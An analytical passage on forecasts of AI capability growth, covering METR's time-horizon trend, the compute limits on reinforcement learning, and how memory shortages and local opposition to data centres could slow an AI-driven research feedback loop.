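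The forum post *METR Time Horizons* includes a resource limit in its forecast. It estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. Growth sped up partly because companies were rapidly moving compute into reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its compute for this kind of training can increase it tenfold by moving chips from other work, but one that already uses 30% can't. The post therefore forecasts slower growth starting in 2026 or 2027, though its median estimate is still three years until AI matches humans in all areas.

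METR's November report found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop further progress over the following 12 months. METR has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more data. The finding also covers only Anthropic, which could get enough chips by outbidding others even during a global shortage.

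None of these forecasts appears to treat memory as a separate limit. They count chips as compute, if at all, and so assume that memory will grow as fast as compute. On the earlier estimates, memory would begin to limit the growth of AI computing between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2028, which is also when AI takes over the research in the faster forecasts.

The effect of that would depend on how strong the loop is. Below the threshold, the loop multiplies the progress that comes from growth in staff and chips. If AI has raised the pace 1.7-fold, a 41% fall in the growth rates of staff and chips would eventually cancel the gain. The memory shortage projected earlier would cut the growth rate of hardware by 58%. Continued growth in staff would partly offset this, but progress could still be slower than it was before AI began to help. Local opposition to data centres could cause a similar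 fall. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.
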